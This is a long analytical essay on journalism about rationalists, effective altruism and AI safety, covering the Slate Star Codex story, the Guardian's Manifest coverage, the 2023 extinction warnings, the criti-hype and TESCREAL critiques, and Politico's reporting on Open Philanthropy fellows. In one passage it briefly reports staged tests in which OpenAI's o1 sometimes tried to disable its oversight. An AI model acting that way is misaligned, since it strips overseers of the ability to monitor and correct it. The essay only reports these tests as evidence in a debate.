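Alexander's strongest complaint concerns Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a book that proposed a link between race and IQ. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray," and in the next sentence that Alexander had elsewhere noted Murray's belief that Black people are "genetically less intelligent than white people." Most readers would conclude that Alexander shared the belief. But the first post was about poverty. Alexander wrote in it that he and Murray both doubted whether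 a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker could learn to code, and that both favored a guaranteed basic income. The post is a little closer to *The Bell Curve* than Alexander's reply suggests, because he also wrote that neither man would "reduce all class differences to heredity," which leaves room for heredity to explain some of them. Still, the post's subject was class, and Metz did not tell readers that.

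When his interviewer raised the passage, Metz defended it by saying that "what I wrote was true." He added that Alexander and his circle often danced around such subjects, and that much of the reporting behind the story had not been published. The passage's two sentences are each accurate, but together they mislead, and readers can't evaluate the unpublished reporting.

Metz also wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort," the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander did so in 2014, about a group that he accused of bullying people until they became suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the sentence out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. Metz was still free to quote it, but he should have told readers this.

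The other two objections are more about interpretation. Metz portrayed Alexander as a poor ally to women in technology, and Alexander replied that, according to several studies, girls lose interest in computing by high school. Spiers, a Gawker co-founder who had been a reader of the blog, answered in *My New Band Is* that peer pressure and a lack of role models drive girls away, so "lose interest" obscures the cause. Metz also linked Alexander to right-wing figures in Silicon Valley such as the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander said that he had met Thiel once, at a party, for about two sentences, and that he had written a 30,000-word condemnation of one of the other figures.

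Alexander believed that the Times had attacked him as revenge for the embarrassment of 2020. He cited the timing and a warning from unnamed people "in the know." Yet in *Still Alive* he had written that nobody at the paper bore him ill will, "at least not originally," and that the reporting turned toward his critics only after he deleted the blog. Spiers found the revenge theory absurd, since a reporter with half a dozen other stories to write hardly thinks about the blogger at all. The deletion explains the change of tone well enough without malice. It turned a minor feature into a much bigger story, and Alexander's contacts in journalism told him that reporters might have wondered what he was hiding.

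Better evidence of Alexander's views appeared only after publication. Topher Brennan posted screenshots of a 2014 email in which Alexander seemed to express some belief in "human biodiversity," a term for the idea that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. According to *Weekend reading*, in the newsletter Newcomer, Alexander would not discuss the email and Brennan called the screenshots "100% real." If they are, Metz may have been closer to the truth than his printed evidence showed. But he did not cite the screenshots, so they could not have justified the Murray passage.

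### The Guardian and Lighthaven

Lightcone builds and runs LessWrong and operates Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that used to be the Rose Garden Inn. In the fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its head, Oliver Habryka, called it the main provider of infrastructure to the rationality and AI safety communities. In June 2024 Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was suing to recover almost $5 million, under the headline "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back." Bankman-Fried founded FTX and was one of effective altruism's biggest donors until the exchange collapsed in a fraud. The "racist ties" were to speakers at Manifest, a Lighthaven conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

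Habryka disputed four points on Twitter. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by a writer who attended the conference, repeated his objections and added a fifth, about Manifund.

| Subject | What the Guardian published | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of Lighthaven | FTX money helped to buy it | No FTX money went into the purchase |
| Lightcone RG, the company that owns the property | Lightcone Infrastructure is its sole member | Its sole member is the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit |
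| The company's registered agent, who receives its legal papers | Habryka | Someone else |
| Request for comment | Habryka did not respond | He never received an email |
| Manifund | A prediction market run by the startup Manifold | An independent grant program |

Quillette says that the Guardian took nearly two days to make the necessary corrections, but does not list them. *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2024) mentions only one. The amended article included Habryka's denial in its tenth paragraph, but did not mention that he had offered evidence for it until about the fiftieth.

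The mistake about Manifund was careless, since checking its homepage would have prevented it. The dispute over the purchase is narrower than either side suggested. FTX paid $1 million to a title company, in two installments, as a deposit on the property. The FTX estate's lawyers called this a loan that Lightcone never repaid. Habryka says that Lightcone never owed the money, that the title company still held it, and that he had tried to put the company in touch with the estate. The sale closed on November 4, 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so his contacts at FTX were no longer there to take the deposit back.

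Figures in the Guardian's article support him. Citing the estate's complaint, Wilson and Winston reported that a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, had lent $20 million for the project, which covered the full $16.5 million purchase price and $3.5 million for renovations. The lawyers also alleged that part of a $1.5 million FTX grant went into the property, but only "upon information and belief," which lawyers write when they suspect something but have yet to prove it. The reporters were entitled to cite a serious law firm's complaint, but they should have made it clearer that a complaint gives one side's case.

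Most of the Guardian's other claims about the money held up, including the headline's claims that Bankman-Fried's company had funded Lightcone and that its estate wanted the money back. Habryka agrees that Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants, all in 2022, and says it had spent or committed nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. He offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5 cents per dollar granted, and the estate refused. He also admits that he ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 on lawyers' advice, which he now thinks was "kind of a mistake." Lightcone later settled with the estate, and Tallinn helped fund the settlement.

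### The speakers at Manifest

None of Habryka's four points concerned the speakers, although Wilson and Winston had named several of the billed guests. Jonathan Anomaly had published the paper "Defending Eugenics." Stephen Hsu had resigned as Michigan State University's vice president for research after protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism. Richard Hanania had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Quillette notes that he has apologized for it.

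Quillette is less convincing on these guests than on the factual errors. It objects that Anomaly is talking about voluntary choices, such as screening embryos, and that the reporters relied on a label many readers would take to mean "Nazi." But the Guardian article quoted his call for a "non-coercive" eugenics. Quillette also complains that the reporters didn't base their attack on another guest, Razib Khan, on anything he had written or said, but the same sentence mentions his letter to VDare, a white-nationalist site.

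The organizers told the Guardian that they knew some guests had controversial views, that they wanted Hanania for his experience with prediction markets, and that they had not invited anyone to talk about race and IQ. This is a reasonable defense of a single invitation, but it is harder to accept alongside the list compiled by Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes effective altruism. In 2023, after protests, the organizers turned Hanania's invitation to speak into a book signing, but they brought him back as a special guest the next year. He and Hsu spoke in 2025, and Hsu and Khan in 2026. The organizers chose to repeat such invitations after public objections, and a newspaper can reasonably report that choice.

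*My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee's account, describes a crowd curious about "scientific racism" who sounded out strangers by professing an interest in "demographics." The same writer called the Guardian article flawed. Several effective altruists complained that others in the movement were discussing the article's errors and hardly mentioning the guests. The errors hurt the critics' cause by giving people who would rather not discuss the guests another subject to focus on.

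### When association is evidence

An association can be good evidence, although people are right to be wary of guilt by association. If organizers know a speaker's views and could easily have picked someone else, the invitation shows at least that they don't consider those views disqualifying, but it doesn't show that they agree with him.

The inference gets weaker with each step between Bankman-Fried and the speakers. The Guardian's headline linked him to Lightcone, which owned Lighthaven, the venue that the Manifest conference rented. Manifest's organizers invited the speakers, and FTX had been bankrupt for a year and a half by the time they spoke. Lightcone is more closely connected to the speakers, though Habryka has said that Lighthaven will rent to almost anyone who pays enough, probably including AI companies whose work he condemns. He also said that he would have subsidized Manifest,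 so his support for the conference went beyond a willingness to rent it space.

Attendees are even weaker evidence, because about 600 people came to Manifest and anyone could buy a ticket. Bentham's Bulldog objects that reporters discredit a group by collecting bad-sounding statements from its members, and a crowd of that size will always supply some. A reporter would need to know how common such views were and whether they were more common than at similar events. One effective altruist guessed that over 10% of attendees were curious about race science, and suggested a survey to find out.

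The journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested much the same to Metz. When he was asking whether Slate Star Codex led its readers into right-wing extremism, she pointed him to the blog's annual reader survey, surveys of other populations, and traffic figures for right-wing sites. In the article, this became advice to "somehow prove statistically which side was right." Metz says he checked everything with her before publication. Her idea was good, though a survey might not show whether the blog had changed its readers or attracted people who already held such views.

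Noah Smith tried a cruder test in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*. He argued that after years of Slate Star Codex, technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. That argument is weaker now that Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen have both backed Trump, in 2024, but their support is not evidence that a blog persuaded them. *Weekend reading* offered the best defense of Metz's approach, arguing that powerful investors seldom explain their politics, so reporters have to study what they read. Indirect evidence is more useful when people won't say what they think. But what investors read is evidence about the investors, and Metz could establish what Alexander thought from his more than 1,500 posts.

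An author's own posts are usually better evidence of his beliefs than his acquaintances are, as long as the posts address the belief in question. *Human biodiversity part 4 Astral Codex Ten* asks why Alexander, if he no longer believes in human biodiversity, hasn't said so loudly. His silence is weak evidence, since he could have many reasons for avoiding the subject. The piece also cites a dialogue that Alexander published himself, which is stronger evidence.

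Reporters can also conflate rationalists with other groups. Wilson and Winston used the acronym TESCREAL, which groups seven movements together, and wrote that these movements had influence with Sam Altman, Andreessen and Musk. Quillette replied that Andreessen is the main patron of the accelerationists, who want the opposite of what most rationalists want. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) withdrew months of attacks on the rationalists and acknowledged that he had sometimes conflated them with effective altruists.

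Grants are usually better evidence of what someone supports than guest lists, because donors choose what to fund. In March 2024 the German newspaper Die Zeit published an article by Nicolas Killian on Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy. Killian traced the foundation's money to research institutes, lobbyists in Brussels and fellowships in Washington. This funding is solid evidence of what Moskovitz wanted to support, but weaker evidence that he influenced the European Union's AI Act. For that claim, Killian relied mainly on meetings, workshops and complaints from people who disliked the lobbying.

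An effective altruist translated the article into English and added a critique, conceding that the article was probably "largely factually correct" but calling it "gravely misleading." The translator reasonably objected to Killian's talk of killer robots, which play little part in the movement's main arguments. The translator also insisted that no sane person considers the end of the world imminent, although some people in the AI safety movement do expect a catastrophe within years. The translator missed that Killian, at least in translation, wrongly tied a well-known statement on extinction risk to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The statement came out at the end of May. The translator blamed the article's faults on the financial pressure on journalists to attract readers, but gave no evidence that this had affected Killian.

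## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge that they were hype

### The letter and the statement

Two short documents brought existential risk from AI into the general news in the spring of 2023. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would agree on safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

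Little of the letter is about extinction. The signatories first asked whether machines should be free to spread propaganda and take over satisfying jobs, and then whether "nonhuman minds" might one day replace people. They asked governments for measures including watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm. The institute has counted 31,810 signatures. The Verge, as quoted by the blog Joe.My.God., named the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Gary Marcus also signed, although he doubted that language models would lead to AGI.

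The second document came out on May 30 and is 22 words long. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. No leader from Meta signed. An announcement posted online the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window," the range of opinions people can voice and still be taken seriously.

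News outlets led with the famous names. The Verge's headline credited "Elon Musk and top AI researchers," and Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) put Musk's name above a reprint of the letter. Musk was an awkward figurehead because reports that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT appeared after the letter came out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted.

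In May the center's headline credited "Top AI Scientists" and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War." This went further than the statement, in which the signatories asked only for a similar priority, which even a small chance of extinction might deserve. The press release also described the signatories as "establishing" extinction as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures only show what the signatories think. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) then attributed the warning to executives instead of scientists. The word mattered because readers will naturally ask what an executive stands to gain from a warning, a question the Los Angeles Times raised in its own report.

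### Criti-hype and the two-sided coin

Critics already had a term for such warnings, "criti-hype," which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay. It refers to criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings, so that the critic and the salesman agree about what the product can do. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, admitted that criti-hype was something "we're often fond of here at Motherboard," where 404 Media's founders used to work. A few weeks before the pause letter, LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the essay excellent and described criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers, "feeding on and mirroring the hype" from its advocates.

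The pause letter fits this description in one important respect, because the institute accepted OpenAI's and Microsoft's account of GPT-4 and used it to raise the alarm. To support the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks," it cited two papers. One was OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the source of the bar exam score that television news repeated and a researcher later revised downward. The other, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, came from researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

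The May statement makes no claim about what any existing system can do, so the charge of criti-hype hardly applies to it. The charge also doesn't show that a warning is wrong. Repeating a company's claim is hype only if the claim goes beyond the evidence, and that has to be checked separately. The institute relied on weak evidence about GPT-4, but it was worried mainly about later systems, which have turned out to be far more capable.

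Chapter 6 of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* describes doomers and boosters as "two sides of the same coin." Bender and Hanna write that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that both sides call AI real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill everyone or solve everyone's problems. She complained that the media present the two as opposite ends of a spectrum. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* did roughly that when it explained the November 2023 fight over Altman's job at OpenAI as a debate between doomers and accelerationists.

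Much of this is accurate. The pause letter ends with a promise of a "flourishing future with AI" and a long "AI summer," and the companies employ many people who fear what they are building. Cory Doctorow saw the same agreement, and in the subtitle of *The real AI fight* (2023) he described accelerationists and effective altruists as united on "something genuinely stupid."

The claim about inevitability is much weaker. The letter's signatories demanded a six-month pause, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought AI's development inevitable. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Hanna also told KQED, according to its computer-generated transcript, that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with two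 endings, one of them human extinction, "works at OpenAI." The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company in 2024, the year before he published it. That makes him a poor example of someone who warns about AI while still building it, though it doesn't disprove the overlap between the two camps.

The coin image also leaves open the main disagreement, which is whether the belief the two groups share is true. Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, "we'd say even nonexistent." *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeated the line in September 2026 for readers alarmed by a new round of warnings. When the book went to press in late 2024, "thin" was defensible, but "nonexistent" was already hard to reconcile with tests like Apollo Research's, in which OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to disable its oversight. Such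 tests are staged and show nothing close to extinction, but they do bear on whether people can keep control of these systems.

*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, objects that *The AI Con* describes the AI of 2020 and that its authors admit they don't use the products. The criticism is fair about capabilities but weaker against the chapters on how employers and government agencies use automation, since a manager can replace staff with a system that works badly.

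### Ideology and funding

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a historical explanation for what the two camps share. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, perhaps to the point of immortality |
| Extropianism | An early organized form of transhumanism, from the late 1980s, committed to perpetual progress |
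| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon push change beyond human understanding |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better |
| Effective altruism | People should direct money and careers to where they do the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future, and on the huge number of people who may live then, matter enormously |

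In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements grew out of one another, often with the same members, and that together they promise a utopia of abundance, immortality and trillions of people living among the stars. Their followers see AGI as the shortest route there. As it seemed to come closer, some began to fear it would kill everyone first, while others wanted to build it faster. On this account, the doomers and the accelerationists want the same future but disagree about the odds of reaching it. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but thinks the ideology explains why anyone set out to build AGI.

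Torres considers the ideology dangerous because, if the future could hold trillions of happy people, almost any sacrifice by people alive today might seem worthwhile. Torres also ties the movements to eugenics, partly through Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper by Torres and Gebru subtitled "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence."

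The most careful reply is Brennan's essay in Asterisk magazine, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan concedes that the TESCREAL concept helps outsiders, and compares it to telling a medieval peasant that Republicans and Democrats both believe in liberal democracy. Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the LessWrong founder who expects AI to kill everyone, both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon be very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

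Torres's own definition makes that mistake easy, because it counts anyone "linked to more than one" of the movements as a "TESCREAList". Someone who reads LessWrong and donates to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice could qualify.

Brennan's other main objection is that the worry about AI doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Those who hold it generally expect dangerous AI well before 2100, within the lifetimes of many people now alive, and the deaths of eight billion people would be reason enough to act. Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about the factual question of how likely AI is to cause extinction. Brennan is right about most of the movement's practical work, though some of its philosophers do base their priorities on the far future. The two sides may agree on policy, since Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research,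 perhaps a permanent one.

The history in the TESCREAL account is mostly sound and helps explain why people in the Bay Area took up AI risk so early, but it can't show that they were wrong. We can examine Hinton's reasons for worrying regardless of what Julian Huxley believed.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, criticizes the reporters. She argues that they passed on the warnings while hiding from their audiences who funds the AI safety movement and where it came from. The 2023 coverage gives her argument some support. In the passage that Joe.My.God. quoted, The Verge introduced one signatory of the pause letter as "Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn." Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, and was an early investor in DeepMind, one of the companies the letter addressed. DW described the Center for AI Safety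 only as an "umbrella group."

Other outlets did better. Daily Maverick's introduction explained that the institute works on existential risk, "particularly existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence." The Los Angeles Times cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who found the center's funding opaque, and reported that the center had not immediately answered the paper's questions about it. Reporters on deadline seem to have left out background that a few of them found quickly, which is careless but not the same as hiding it. Readers of the two documents deserved to know about the donors, as they would with any advocacy group. But the donors don't explain why Hinton signed, since he had already given up his job at Google.

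### Warnings as marketing

The charge that such warnings are advertising, or doom marketing, predates the May statement. In March 2023 Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued that Altman had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, since "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy." Kantrowitz also suspected a political motive, and thought the campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had already shown that a company can ask for rules and then gain a say in how lawmakers write them.

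Critics often conflate the claim that the extinction warnings benefit AI companies with the claim that the people issuing them don't believe them. Each claim requires its own evidence, because a company can profit from a sincere warning and an insincere one can backfire.

The claim that AI companies benefited from the warnings is plausible but difficult to measure. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They also observe that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. That comparison is limited, because danger is not part of a cigarette's appeal, whereas AI investors are paying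 for the same ability that makes the technology frightening. Customers such as hospitals and banks, however, want software they can control, and would be unlikely to pay more for a system whose maker says it may escape.

One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check its arguments with some care, but this one holds up fairly well. Nobody has separated the effect of the warnings on investment from the effect of the products, so the claim that the companies gained from the warnings remains a reasonable guess.

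The evidence on sincerity is clearer, at least for the movement as a whole, because its arguments are older than the companies. In 1965, I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion," in which a machine repeatedly improves itself. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, a year before DeepMind existed, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI. Torres, a critic of the movement, writes that both companies came into being partly because of longtermists. The companies therefore cannot have invented the argument as advertising, though they could still have used it that way.

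The TESCREAL argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings were insincere. If Silicon Valley's leaders belong to something like a secular religion with AGI as its god or demon, as Torres maintains, then they presumably mean what they say about it. Critics can consistently argue that some executives are believers and others are cynics, but then they have to identify which executives belong to each group.

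The executives' conduct in 2023 doesn't settle whether the warnings were hype. No executive of a major AI company backed the March letter, which would have delayed their companies' work by six months. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the May statement, which committed them to nothing. A cynic would have behaved this way, but so would someone who feared AI and expected a less careful rival to build it anyway. Cases in which a warning costs a company money, for instance because the company holds back a product, provide better evidence. The first large test of that kind came in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

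Motive is also a poor guide because AI executives were on both sides. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and dismissed much of the rest as speculation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticized the focus on doomsday scenarios. LeCun endorsed the idea of criti-hype while Meta was building language models. If readers should discount Altman's warnings because OpenAI might benefit from them, they should also discount Meta's reassurance, since a company that expects regulation has an incentive to call the danger imaginary.

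Critics disagree about the charge. Feedbagel's *Cory Doctorow's Critique of AI Doomerism* quotes an April 2026 essay in which Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy," though he also recognizes "kindred spirits" among some doomers. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, write from the left and are hostile to the technology companies, yet they think dismissing things as hype, or doomerism as advertising, "falls woefully short" of explaining what is going on.

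### The distraction argument

Many critics care less about why people warn of extinction than about the problems those warnings draw attention away from. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public, also quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Bender and Hanna raise climate change in a passage that Walters (2025) highlights in *The ouroboros of hype*. They write that people truly concerned about humanity's future would be working to decarbonise, but that there is instead a rush toward models that use ever more energy.

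The safety movement's usual reply is that people can worry about two things at once. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the press release for the May statement, and the center's list of dangers includes personalized disinformation. This shows that the movement's leaders don't deny present harms. Experiments would be needed to test whether their audience forgets about those harms.

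Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data, so they could not quietly choose the ones that came true.

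Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic: extinction, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

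The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

| Study | What participants rated about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
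| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment allows for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Six of the seven effects go in the opposite direction from the one the critics predict, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception, the drop in Study 2, narrowly misses the threshold, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi tested for it again in Study 3 with a larger American sample.

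The paper's title is stronger than these results justify, since failing to find a consistent effect does not show that there is none. Hoes and Gilardi repeat the stronger claim in their introduction and discussion, but when reporting the results they say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Still, three large experiments tested the hypothesis fairly and gave it little support. Participants also started out more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, though they rated the impact of the two about equally.

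AI safety supporters welcomed the study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that Hoes had referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the finding, so any bias she had probably ran against the result. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments don't test several of the critics' other complaints. Participants read five headlines once, while newspaper readers may see such stories for years. Because the comparison group read nothing, the effects in the table show what an extinction story adds to a reader's worries, not what readers lose when an editor runs it in place of a story about a faulty benefits system. Hoes and Gilardi also surveyed the public, not legislators, editors or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published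 in September 2026, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions are distracted, including in what they fund and what regulators attend to. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The evidence about lawmakers is mostly a handful of examples. Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In Britain, the House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. These politicians had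 plainly not forgotten about present harms. But the critics would need to know what they would have done without the extinction warnings, and nobody does.

The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is the harder case for the safety movement. Swoboda and colleagues accept that it emphasized existential risk, but reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on habitat loss. That may be a good reason for the agenda, but time spent on one subject at a two-day summit is still unavailable for others. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that "some distraction" is possible, and give the example of cleaning bias out of training data, which might be a priority for people worried about present harms but useless against extinction.

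The effect on news space is easier to judge. Existential risk came up so rarely in the 27-country study of AI news that it can't have displaced much other coverage in total, at least on free websites. It may have taken up a larger share of front pages, where the two 2023 documents had their greatest success, but the study did not measure prominence.

Other subjects may hold the public's attention better than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction would do better to talk about these harms, which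 critics accuse them of hiding.

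## Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy in Washington

From October 2023, Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, reported in a series of articles that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding AI policy staff across Washington. Reporters can trace this kind of funding more easily than they can measure whether talk of extinction distracts senators. Bordelon was right about the money and the jobs. His sources also suggested that the money was steering policy, which is harder to establish. A think tank funded by the foundation did help draft an executive order, but nobody has shown that a fellow funded by the foundation changed a bill.

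### The Horizon fellows

The first story, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington," came out on October 13, 2023. It centered on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon.

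The fellows were newsworthy because of where they worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) recounts that Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had recently unveiled plans for licensing AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two of the congressional committees that write AI rules.

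Much of this was already public. In its grants database, Open Philanthropy listed $2,869,940 for the first class of fellows in 2022 and named all 15 of them with their hosts. Two went to the Senate, three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits. One of the Senate fellows had come from the chipmaker Nvidia, and according to his biography on Open Philanthropy's site he supported Heinrich's technology and energy work and the Senate AI Caucus. Horizon advertised its 2023 class on Twitter that August. Lazzaro wrote that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence, although both organizations described the arrangement on their own websites. Bordelon contributed by putting the lists together and noticing how many of the people on them were connected to the senators in charge of AI.

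The arrangement was also legal. Lazzaro explained that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics objected that it created conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the fellows were in a position "to potentially write new laws and regulations" in a field where their funder had a stake.

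The stake could be financial or ideological. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service that summarized Bordelon's story, noted that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Bordelon had found several connections to Anthropic. Even some effective altruists thought these ties were fair to raise. But no one can tell from the grant records which kind of stake it was, because a donor who wants a favored company to win might fund the same fellowship as one who fears that AI will kill everyone.

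Some of Bordelon's sources thought the two motives led to the same policy. If the government licensed advanced AI, companies that already had licenses would face fewer competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, said that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden well-resourced companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not start-ups. They can both be right, because a rule that applies only above a certain level of capability spares a small company until it tries to catch up with the leaders.

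### From placement to influence

A fellow placed in an office has a chance to influence a bill, but to show that one did, a reporter would need a draft, an email, or a colleague who saw a provision change. Neither Lazzaro nor the Daily Caller News Foundation mentions such evidence in retelling the October story. The 2023 fellows had also started only that summer, so they had been in their offices for a few months at most.

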